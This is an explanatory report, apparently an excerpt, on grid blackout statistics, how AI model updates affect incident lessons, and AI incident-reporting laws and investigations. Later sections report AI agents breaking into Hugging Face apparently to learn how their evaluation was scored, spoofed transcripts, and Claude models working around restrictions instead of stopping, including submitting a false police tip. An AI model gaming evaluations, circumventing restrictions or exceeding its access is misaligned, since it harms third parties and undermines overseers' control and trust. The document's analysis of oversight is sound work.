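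When α is close to 1, each tenfold range of sizes contributes about equally to the total power lost. Blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts are then about a tenth as common as those of 100 to 1,000 but ten times as large. The largest blackouts do more of the damage if they also last longer. Carreras and colleagues assumed that larger blackouts last longer, and estimated that western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried about 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000. If cost depends only on the megawatts lost, the ratio falls to less than three. Hines and colleagues found no significant link between size and duration, which supports the lower figure, but duration records are poor.

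The heavy tail also makes average size nearly useless for tracking progress. In the western grid, blackouts above 100 megawatts had a true average size of about 1,500 megawatts. A single year has only about five of these blackouts, so its average is typically off by around 2,000 megawatts. A ten-year average has only about a 50% chance of being within 500 megawatts of the true value. A lower average over a decade may therefore mean only that no huge blackout happened to occur.

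Carreras and colleagues also used the Hurst exponent to look for signs that past blackouts influence later ones. A value of 0.5 means that the past has no influence, and a higher value means that bad periods tend to follow bad periods. For power lost, they found 0.60 in the eastern grid and 0.46 in the western. They consider the eastern result a mild effect, consistent with the OPA model, in which blackouts prompt upgrades. They consider the western result inconclusive. A gradual increase in reporting could also push the figure above 0.5. Even if the eastern effect is real, it does not show that blackouts make later ones rarer, because a value above 0.5 means that bad periods persist.

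### How long it takes to detect an improvement

Suppose a grid has 12 large blackouts a year, roughly the rate that Hines and colleagues found, and that hardening then prevents a fifth of them. The count falls from 120 in the ten years before the change to 96 in the ten years after. If blackouts occur independently, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is the square root of the two counts added together. The fall is therefore

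(120 − 96)/√(120 + 96) = 24/14.7 ≈ 1.6

standard errors. Researchers usually require about two before they rule out luck. With this much data, they would detect a real 20% improvement only about 37% of the time. To raise that to 80%, they would need about 30 years of records before the change and another 30 after it. North America has had mandatory standards for only 19.

Most fixes would also prevent far fewer than a fifth of large blackouts. Operator error contributed to 8.5% of the blackouts that affected more than 50,000 customers, according to Hines and colleagues. If better training eliminated all of these, a count of 120 large blackouts would fall to about 110, a difference well within ordinary variation.

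Real failures are harder to analyse than this example because they come in clusters. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* counts 14 events in the western grid that each disconnected three or more pieces of equipment, four of them related to a single incident. Clusters make the count vary more between periods, so researchers need even more years of data.

It takes even longer to tell whether the largest blackouts have become rarer. If one occurs every 20 years on average, the chance of going 20 years without one is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%, even if nothing has improved. The chance falls to 5% only when the gap reaches about 60 years.

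North America has had two blackouts of roughly 60,000 megawatts, after adjusting for growth, in 1965 and 2003. If the 38 years between them are typical, there was about a 55% chance that the 23 years since 2003 would pass without another, even if nobody had fixed anything. A single interval is a very rough guide to the average, but it suggests that the long quiet period is weak evidence either way about whether the reforms after 2003 worked.

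### The main grid since 2020

NERC now has much better data, but its detailed comparisons cover only a few years at a time. NERC gives each day a severity score that combines lost generation, disconnected transmission equipment and lost load. The table shows the yearly totals from NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025).

| Year | Total severity score | Part from lost load | Hours in which operators shed load |
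|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 477.9 | 72.5 | 22 |
| 2021 | 536.6 | 96.6 | 71 |
| 2022 | 519.3 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| 2023 | 471.7 | 50.5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 493.0 | 51.8 | 0.4 |

The total score shows no clear trend. There were far fewer hours of load shedding in 2023 and 2024 than in the first three years, but neither year had a storm as severe as the February 2021 freeze. Two days of that freeze account for 28% of 2021's score for lost load.

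Weather now causes most of the largest failures of transmission equipment. From 2020 to 2024, NERC counted 62 events that each involved at least 20 outages of lines or transformers. Weather caused 61 of them, and birds caused the other. In 2024, only six transmission failures unrelated to weather cut off enough customers to meet NERC's reporting criteria, and three of those cut off 86 megawatts or less.

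The evidence does not fully support NERC's description of the transmission system as "demonstrably more reliable and resilient" in its announcement *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges*. To measure recovery from storms, NERC compared 2019–2023 with 2020–2024. These periods share four of their five years, so any difference comes from replacing 2019 with 2024. The average time to restore 95% of the failed equipment after a hurricane fell from nine days to seven, but after thunderstorms it rose slightly.

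NERC's 2026 report, which covers 2025, found that power plants performed better in the hardest week of winter, partly because of weatherization, according to the American Public Power Association. Over the whole year, however, unplanned failures made 9.2% of conventional generation unavailable, compared with the usual 7–8%. Utility Dive reported that coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants caused most of the increase. Many of the coal plants are more than 40 years old, and neither type was designed to start and stop as often as operators now require. Any benefit from weatherization is therefore not visible in the yearly rate.

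### Hours without power

Electricity customers in the United States lost power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, nearly twice the yearly average of the previous decade. In *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) attributes 80% of those hours to major events such as hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton. Utility Dive reported that major events caused nearly nine hours of interruptions per customer that year, compared with nearly four a year from 2014 to 2023, while other interruptions usually average about two hours a year.

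These figures are a poor measure of main-grid failures, because most interruptions begin on the local lines that run along streets, where a fallen branch can cut off a neighbourhood without affecting the rest of the grid. Hines and colleagues estimated that the events in NERC's records accounted for only about 4% of all customer interruptions. A bad hurricane season can double the national average even without a cascading failure.

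Leaving out major events does not isolate the main grid either. A day counts as a major event when interruptions exceed a threshold based on the company's previous five years, whatever the cause. A blackout like the one in Texas in 2021, which began with a shortage of generation rather than damaged local lines, would therefore be counted with hurricanes.

Outage duration excluding major events is still useful for judging routine upkeep. In Puerto Rico it reached 36 hours per customer in 2025, up 19% from the year before, according to EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events*. It doesn't take decades of data to tell that a grid with 36 hours of such interruptions is in worse condition than one with two hours.

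### Measures that respond sooner

Small failures that can lead to a blackout are much more common than blackouts, so they give an earlier indication of whether a fix works. For example, NERC records about 400 tree-caused events a year (0.046 an hour) on lines of 100 kV and above. A 20% drop would amount to about three standard errors after a single year, under the same assumption of independence. Storms knock down many trees at once, so a fair comparison would also have to account for the weather. To judge FAC-003, the tree-clearance standard, analysts would need to separate out the higher-voltage lines it covers.

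Other measures correspond to other lessons from past blackouts:

- **Operating limits.** NERC counts how often operators exceed the limits meant to prevent a cascade for more than ten minutes. In the eastern grid and Quebec, this happened 38 times in 2019 and once in 2024.
- **Relays.** WECC tracks the share of protection operations in which equipment acts when it should not, or fails to act when it should.
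- **Frequency.** NERC measures how close each disturbance comes to triggering automatic load shedding. In 2024 frequency never came within a third of a hertz of that level in the disturbances it analysed.
- **Cold weather.** The share of power plants that fail in storms of similar severity is better evidence about winterization than the absence of blackouts.

Changes in reporting can distort these measures too. The 38 violations in 2019 were a record largely because one company had installed a better detection system. The company then worked to reduce violations, so much of the fall since 2019 is probably real. But a comparison starting in 2018 would have made operation appear to get worse because monitoring had improved.

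Each measure also covers only part of the danger. The frequency measure, for example, would give little warning of a collapse from high voltage like the one in Spain and Portugal. Fewer tree contacts would be good evidence that companies were keeping their lines clear, but not that huge blackouts had become rarer, because companies might respond by running the grid closer to its limits.

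## Whether lessons stay valid when AI components are updated every few months

Counting tree contacts or relay errors can show within a few years whether a fix works, as long as the equipment stays much the same. That may not be true of AI components, the parts of an infrastructure system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, such as Cloudflare's bot-detection model. A supplier may replace such a model several times before investigators finish explaining a failure, and some of their findings would then describe a model no longer in use.

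### How long inquiries take and how long models last

Final reports on major accidents take anywhere from a few months to nearly three years.

| Event | Final report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| European grid split, November 2006 | January 2007 | 3 months |
| North American blackout, August 2003 | April 2004 | 8 months |
| Texas freeze, February 2021 | November 2021 | 9 months |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | March 2026 | 11 months |
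| Midair collision near Washington, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| Key Bridge collapse, March 2024 | November 2025 | 20 months |
| West Fertilizer explosion, April 2013 | January 2016 | 33 months |

Investigators can publish urgent findings sooner, as the NTSB did about six weeks after the Washington collision.

AI companies release new models much more often than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic released new versions of its Opus model in May, August and November 2025 and in February 2026. Customers can usually stay on an older version until the company retires it, but the time allowed varies widely. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its programming interface in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, after 22 months. A grid operator that trains its own forecasting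 model can leave it unchanged for years.

Suppose a component changes every three months and an inquiry takes 11 months, as it did for Iberia. The inquiry then spans 11/3 ≈ 3.7 updates, or nearly four versions. If 80% of the findings survived each update, the share that still applied when the report came out would be

0.8^(11/3) ≈ 0.44,

or about 44%. After an inquiry as long as the one into the West Fertilizer explosion, it would be 9%. The 80% is an invented figure.

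The calculation also assumes that every finding is equally likely to expire. Suppose instead that half of the findings never expire and that 60% of the others survive each update. The first update again leaves 80%, but after 11 months the share is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^(11/3) ≈ 0.58,

and it never falls below half, however long the inquiry takes. The value of a slow inquiry therefore depends mostly on how many of its findings are the kind that last.

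### Findings that expire and findings that last

Findings about how one version of a model behaved are the most likely to expire. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same programming tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which a person could ignore but which would have caused software that ran the answers automatically to fail. The drop therefore does not mean the model had become worse at programming. The test is old and compares only two versions, so it shows that an update can break a working system but not how often this happens.

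Findings about the system around the model usually stay valid longer than findings about the model itself because they apply to whichever version is running, though people can still undo the resulting fixes.

| Lasting measure | What it prevents | How it can lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A tool deletes or changes a live system by mistake | Someone widens the tool's access to save time |
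| Staged rollout | A faulty version reaches every machine at once | Some kinds of change go out by a faster route, as at Cloudflare |
| Manual fallback | Service stops when the model fails | Staff lose the skill to work without it |
| Limits on what one component can affect | A local fault spreads to other services | New services come to depend on the component |

A company can also keep a lesson useful after updates by recording the situation that caused a failure and testing every later version on it, which programmers call a regression test. This protects against the return of a known fault, but an update can also introduce new faults that the recorded situations don't reveal.

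### Advice and control

Many AI components in infrastructure only give advice. Grid operators have used neural networks to forecast demand since the 1990s, and many now forecast wind and solar output with machine learning. Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California use a generative AI tool to search technical documents. A wrong forecast or search result causes harm only if a person or another program acts on it.

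Other components control equipment directly. Google's AI system recommended data centre cooling settings to staff in 2016, but by 2018 it was adjusting the cooling itself within fixed limits. Staff could switch back to conventional controls at any time. In a driverless car, software has to brake and steer too quickly for a remote worker to approve each action.

The distinction between advisory tools and controllers is less useful if staff follow advice without checking it, because the tool then has much of a controller's power.

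### AI tools and outages at Amazon

Some of the best-known outages linked to AI coding tools happened at Amazon, which disputes much of the reporting. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that AWS had at least two outages after engineers let such tools make changes on their own. One outage lasted 13 hours. The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody else had to approve their changes.

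Amazon replied that there was only one such event, in December 2025, and that a misconfigured role had given too much access. The event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called it user error that could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

The two accounts differ on whether to blame the AI, but both support Amazon's new requirement that a second person review access to live systems. It should work as well with next year's coding tool as with the one involved in December. It would have been just as sensible before the outage, since people also make mistakes with broad permissions.

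Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The reference was deleted before the meeting for which Amazon had prepared the document.

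Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The deleted reference suggests that at least one person at Amazon saw a wider pattern, but Amazon may have removed it because it was wrong. An executive reportedly planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues (Fortune, 2026), but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements.

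The outdated wiki page would have remained a problem after any update to the AI tool. Old records do little harm while nobody reads them, but an AI tool can present them as current advice. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have, and that finding does not depend on the tool either.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, provides a better test of whether a software fix lasts, because regulators have followed its cars for more than a year. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus but drove on too early.

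An update had brought out the fault. Waymo's software already included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A version released on August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes concluded that a waiting car was in the bus's way and should move. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the dates:

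- **September 22:** the first known incident
- **October 30:** a decision to release a fix outside the normal schedule
- **November 5–17:** a staged rollout to all 3,067 affected cars
- **December 10:** the formal recall, after the work was complete

The process took eight weeks from the first incident to the last updated car. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

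Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, though some may have happened before the rollout was complete. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The human check was meant to be a safeguard, but the worker's wrong answer caused this failure, so correcting the software's predictions could not have prevented it.

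In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the rollout, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the review is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March.

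The fix did not end the problem, but it may have helped. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months before the rollout ended, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there were 12 incidents in those two months and 18 in the next nine, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from six to two. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

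### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had more trouble with road works. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

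This time Waymo changed the software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The new version was meant to recognize construction zones better, prioritize them over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began the update on June 16, resumed freeway trips on June 25 and updated the last car on June 29.

Cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one car then drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. It has recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, including a newer generation that the summer recall did not cover.

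For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. According to NHTSA, Waymo took a similar approach to flooded roads in April, when it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a software fix. Such limits are crude and passengers lose a service, but a car kept off freeways cannot drive into a closed freeway lane, whichever software version it runs.

These are two faults at one company, and incidents that regulators investigate are not a fair sample of all software fixes. Waymo also fixed a fault in how its cars responded to police hand signals before it filed that recall. But the school bus and closed lane cases show that a company can own every vehicle, install a fix within two weeks and still see the same kind of failure a few months later.

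### Patches for flaws that AI has found

AI can also strain infrastructure that contains no AI components. In November 2026, after a week of outages at American companies and agencies, officials and bankers blamed hurried security patches. AI models had found many flaws in existing software, and the software's owners were rushing to fix them before attackers with similar tools could exploit them.

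*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October update repaired about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage would have risen from about 16% to about 75%. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and fixes that arrive in one tested package are not independent. The risk per fix could also rise if staff have less time to test each one.

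Several people in a position to know supported the explanation:

- Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) gave it to members of Congress, according to three unnamed sources in a Washington Sun report that Stanciuc describes.
- A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and at banks (Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*).
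- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*).
- Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, blamed real-time patching for recent problems at banks (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

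The public evidence about individual outages is much thinner. On November 18 Hochstein reviewed the nine outages on his list and found explicit reporting of security patching in only one, at the NSA, where a patch for flaws in the programming language PHP had slowed the agency's classified network. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Microsoft and the FAA gave technical explanations that did not depend on a security patch.

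The patching explanation is therefore well supported for the NSA, plausible for the banks, and mostly conjecture for the other outages. Moynihan spoke six days after Hochstein's review and knows his own bank's systems, but a bank also has reason to prefer an explanation that attributes outages to its diligence. The companies' brief statements do not rule out security fixes, which could have been part of an "internal update." Administration officials said the outages were not connected, which is compatible with the patching explanation because several companies can make separate mistakes under the same pressure.

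In December 2025, a security fix led to a well-documented outage at Cloudflare. Rolling out such a fix more slowly gives testers more time to find a mistake, but it also gives attackers more time to use the flaw.

Companies can ease the pressure by hiring, though this costs money. Bank of America has added 1,000 contractors to the 3,000 employees who work on flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, Forlini reports. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall as companies clear old flaws from their software. He may be right about existing code, but companies keep writing new code, and better models may find flaws that today's models miss.

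### What faster repair can achieve

Software owners can repair a whole fleet in days or even minutes, whereas American power plant owners have years to install new freeze protection. Waymo took 12 days to roll out its school-bus fix and 13 to update its cars for construction zones, partly because it released each update in stages. Releasing them faster would have increased the risk of a new fault reaching every car at once.

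After an incident involving one car, a fleet operator such as Waymo can also change the behaviour of every car it owns, whereas other drivers learn little from one person's mistake at a school bus. Rivers notes that the company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is correct, the cars can be much safer overall even though some fixes fail.

AI can also shorten the investigation. In 2024 Meta tested a tool that searches recent code changes for the cause of an outage. In 42% of past investigations in one large codebase, the tool listed the right change among its five most likely causes. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure probably understates what such tools can do now. It measures how often the tool found the cause, not how much sooner service returned. Cloudflare's AI code reviewers could prevent some failures, but the company has not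 published how many faults they catch.

These advantages are greatest where failures are small and frequent. Waymo's cars encounter school buses every school day, so the company can find out within weeks whether a fix works. A power plant in Texas may go ten years without a severe freeze. If the plant relied on an AI component that changed every three months, it would go through about 40 versions in that time, and most of them would never run during a severe freeze. The owner would have to test each version on recorded or simulated freezes and keep a way to run the plant without the component.

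## Who investigates AI incidents, and how fast

Regulators could track Waymo's faults because American law already requires vehicle manufacturers to report safety defects. No agency has a comparable job for AI models in general. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report serious AI incidents but leave most of the investigating to the company that built the model.

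### Who must report what

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | In practice postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
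| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |

The EU law separates the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A power company that buys a grid-control program is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 73* makes the provider responsible for sending the report, investigating the incident and correcting the fault. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry.

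Deployers must tell the provider about a serious incident "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider's two-day reporting period can start when the deployer finds out. If a power company discovers a failure at noon on Monday and waits the full 24 hours to tell the provider, the provider has until noon on Wednesday to send at least an incomplete first report.

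For infrastructure failures, the two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible, according to the definition reproduced in draft guidance by the European Commission (2025). A blackout that engineers reverse within hours may not qualify, though it could still fall under the longer deadlines if it seriously harmed people or property. The high-risk rules for safety components also exclude software that only optimizes performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

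Under the AI Act, providers that already report under equivalent EU laws have to report only violations of fundamental rights. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the example of critical infrastructure covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, so authorities would still hear of a major failure, but those that specialize in AI might not. A software supplier that NIS2 does not cover would apparently still have to file the AI Act's two-day report, because the exemption depends on the provider's own reporting duties.

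### When the European duty begins

Sources disagree about whether Article 73 already applies. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists it as applicable since August 2, 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

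The central bank's reading is more convincing in practice. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules that define high-risk systems but does not change when Article 73 starts to apply. The reporting duty may formally apply, but until those rules take effect, there are no high-risk systems to report on. According to the law firm Cooley, lawmakers allowed the delay mainly because the technical standards were not ready.

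The Act's high-risk rules cover systems on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A power company could therefore run an AI component installed in 2027 for years without those rules applying to it.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. This duty was not postponed, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

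### The American laws

Both state laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A capable model trained with less is exempt. In Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
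- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An ordinary blackout caused by an AI tool would probably not meet the definition.

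California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The report can be very short, since the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

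CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and that companies may have trade secrets removed even from the versions legislators see. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of a report are unclear. The law improves reporting, the first step of the learning loop, but does not ensure an investigation.

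New York's deadline is much shorter, and its new office may later require more information after an incident. The office's first public summary is not due until 2028. Before the law took effect, legislators cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Neither state law places duties on a power company or airline that only uses someone else's model. American power companies already report large blackouts to the Department of Energy, but neither law requires them to say whether an AI component was involved.

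No federal statute has overridden the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge them in court. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding their own incident-reporting duties for AI developers. But one of its two sponsors now wants to let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

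### What an investigator needs

Logs should record what the model received, what it produced, which tools it used and what people approved. They must also be stored where the model cannot change them. The AI Act will require companies to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. The inquiry into the Iberian blackout took 11 months. Logs could be deleted before an inquiry that long ends, so investigators would need to have them preserved as soon as it starts.

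To identify what failed, investigators need the model's exact weights and the rest of the system as it was at the time, including the model's instructions, its tools and the documents it searched. The model's name is not enough, because a company can change those other parts without changing the model.

With these, they can replay the event, but one replay proves little because most language models choose their words partly at random. If a model makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replays is

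1 − 0.999ⁿ.

A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 replays, and about a 95% chance in 3,000. Replaying an agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, is harder because investigators also have to recreate the websites and other agents it interacted with.

When a company retires a model, its customers and outside researchers usually lose the ability to run these tests. The company can still run them if it keeps the weights, which, unlike physical wreckage, do not corrode. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Preserved weights help only if someone has also kept the old settings and tools, and if investigators have a right to use them.

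The EU's AI Office can order a company to explain a system, give access to it and keep the relevant data. But its powers mainly cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The law leaves critical infrastructure to national authorities, which can also inspect premises and demand documents. In the United States, the NTSB can compel evidence in a transport accident, but no agency has a general power to do so after an AI incident.

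### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR published the report on August 26, about six weeks after the events it mainly covers.

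That is about as fast as the NTSB's urgent recommendations after the 2025 collision near Washington, and far faster than a typical final report. The investigators also saw internal records that outsiders could not otherwise have examined. They concluded that the agents' main motive was probably to learn how their evaluation was scored, and such a motive is hard to establish from the victim's side alone.

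The speed of the investigation limited how much the three investigators could check. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Even if all three investigators were there for all six days, each would have had to read more than 3,800 messages a day to cover them all. Of the transcripts they examined, 7% were spoofed, so a transcript did not reliably show what an agent had done.

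METR took no payment, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report said so. But OpenAI chose the period in scope, July 7 to 13 (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI later described another episode on July 19, in which five agents ran commands on its own research computers (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). An investigator that OpenAI could not limit to a set period might have treated the two episodes as one failure.

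### Anthropic's inquiry into its own models

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported on October 9 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one July case, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

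The reporting laws would probably not have shortened that delay. The tip caused no known death or injury and posed no catastrophic risk, so it does not appear to meet California's definition of a reportable incident. The 15-day deadline would also have started only when Anthropic discovered the incident, and part of the delay was in discovering it.

A company investigating itself has the best access to evidence but the strongest reason to describe the damage as small. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the cases, since outsiders might never have connected them. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. While the suspension lasts, it prevents a repeat in those evaluations, whichever model version is being tested.

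### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since given outside evaluators ongoing access. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR employees' reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

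OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator who already knows a company's systems can start work on the day of an incident, before logs expire or engineers change the model. Evaluators may also notice near misses that never reach a regulator. Their position is only partly like that of bank examiners, who have access by law and whom a bank cannot dismiss. An AI company grants evaluators access by agreement and could decline to renew it after an unwelcome report.

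### Liability and candour

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court can order a company to preserve and hand over evidence, which a voluntary inquiry cannot do. If the state wins, the cost could also give other developers a reason to spend more on containment.

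However, the suit came less than three months after METR's report. Whether or not the report influenced the suit, other companies may now hesitate to invite investigators who will publish what they find. American aviation law reduces this problem by barring NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts can still hear the underlying facts, so victims can still sue. Reports on AI incidents have no such protection.

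### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States briefly had a board that investigated major computer security failures, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under an executive order and modeled it on the NTSB. Its members were government officials and industry experts who served part-time.

The U.S. Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews. The last was published in April 2024, nearly eight months after it was announced, and found that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

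The board's record supports the case for such a body, since it publicly criticized one of the government's largest software suppliers. But it could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate. Some members worked for companies that competed with those under review. Because Congress had not created the board, the department could dismiss all its members without a vote in Congress.

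### Proposals for a permanent investigator

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued since the 2010s for a national algorithm safety board modelled on the NTSB. In the summer of 2026, METR made the more modest proposal that companies systematically log incidents and investigate the most serious ones for root causes, including how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR would ideally have independent researchers do this work or at least review it.

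Companies object that investigators would see trade secrets, and that a detailed account of an attack could help others repeat it. These are good reasons to withhold some details but not to keep the whole investigation private. Aircraft manufacturers also have secrets, and the NTSB still publishes its findings. A board could release the cause and the recommended fix first, then publish the technical details once other companies had fixed the same weakness.

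A more serious obstacle is that many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. The NTSB has the same problem with aircraft. It lets manufacturers' engineers help establish the facts but writes the conclusions itself. An AI board could do the same, though it would still need enough specialists of its own to recognize a misleading explanation. It would also have to choose its cases carefully, because METR has already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

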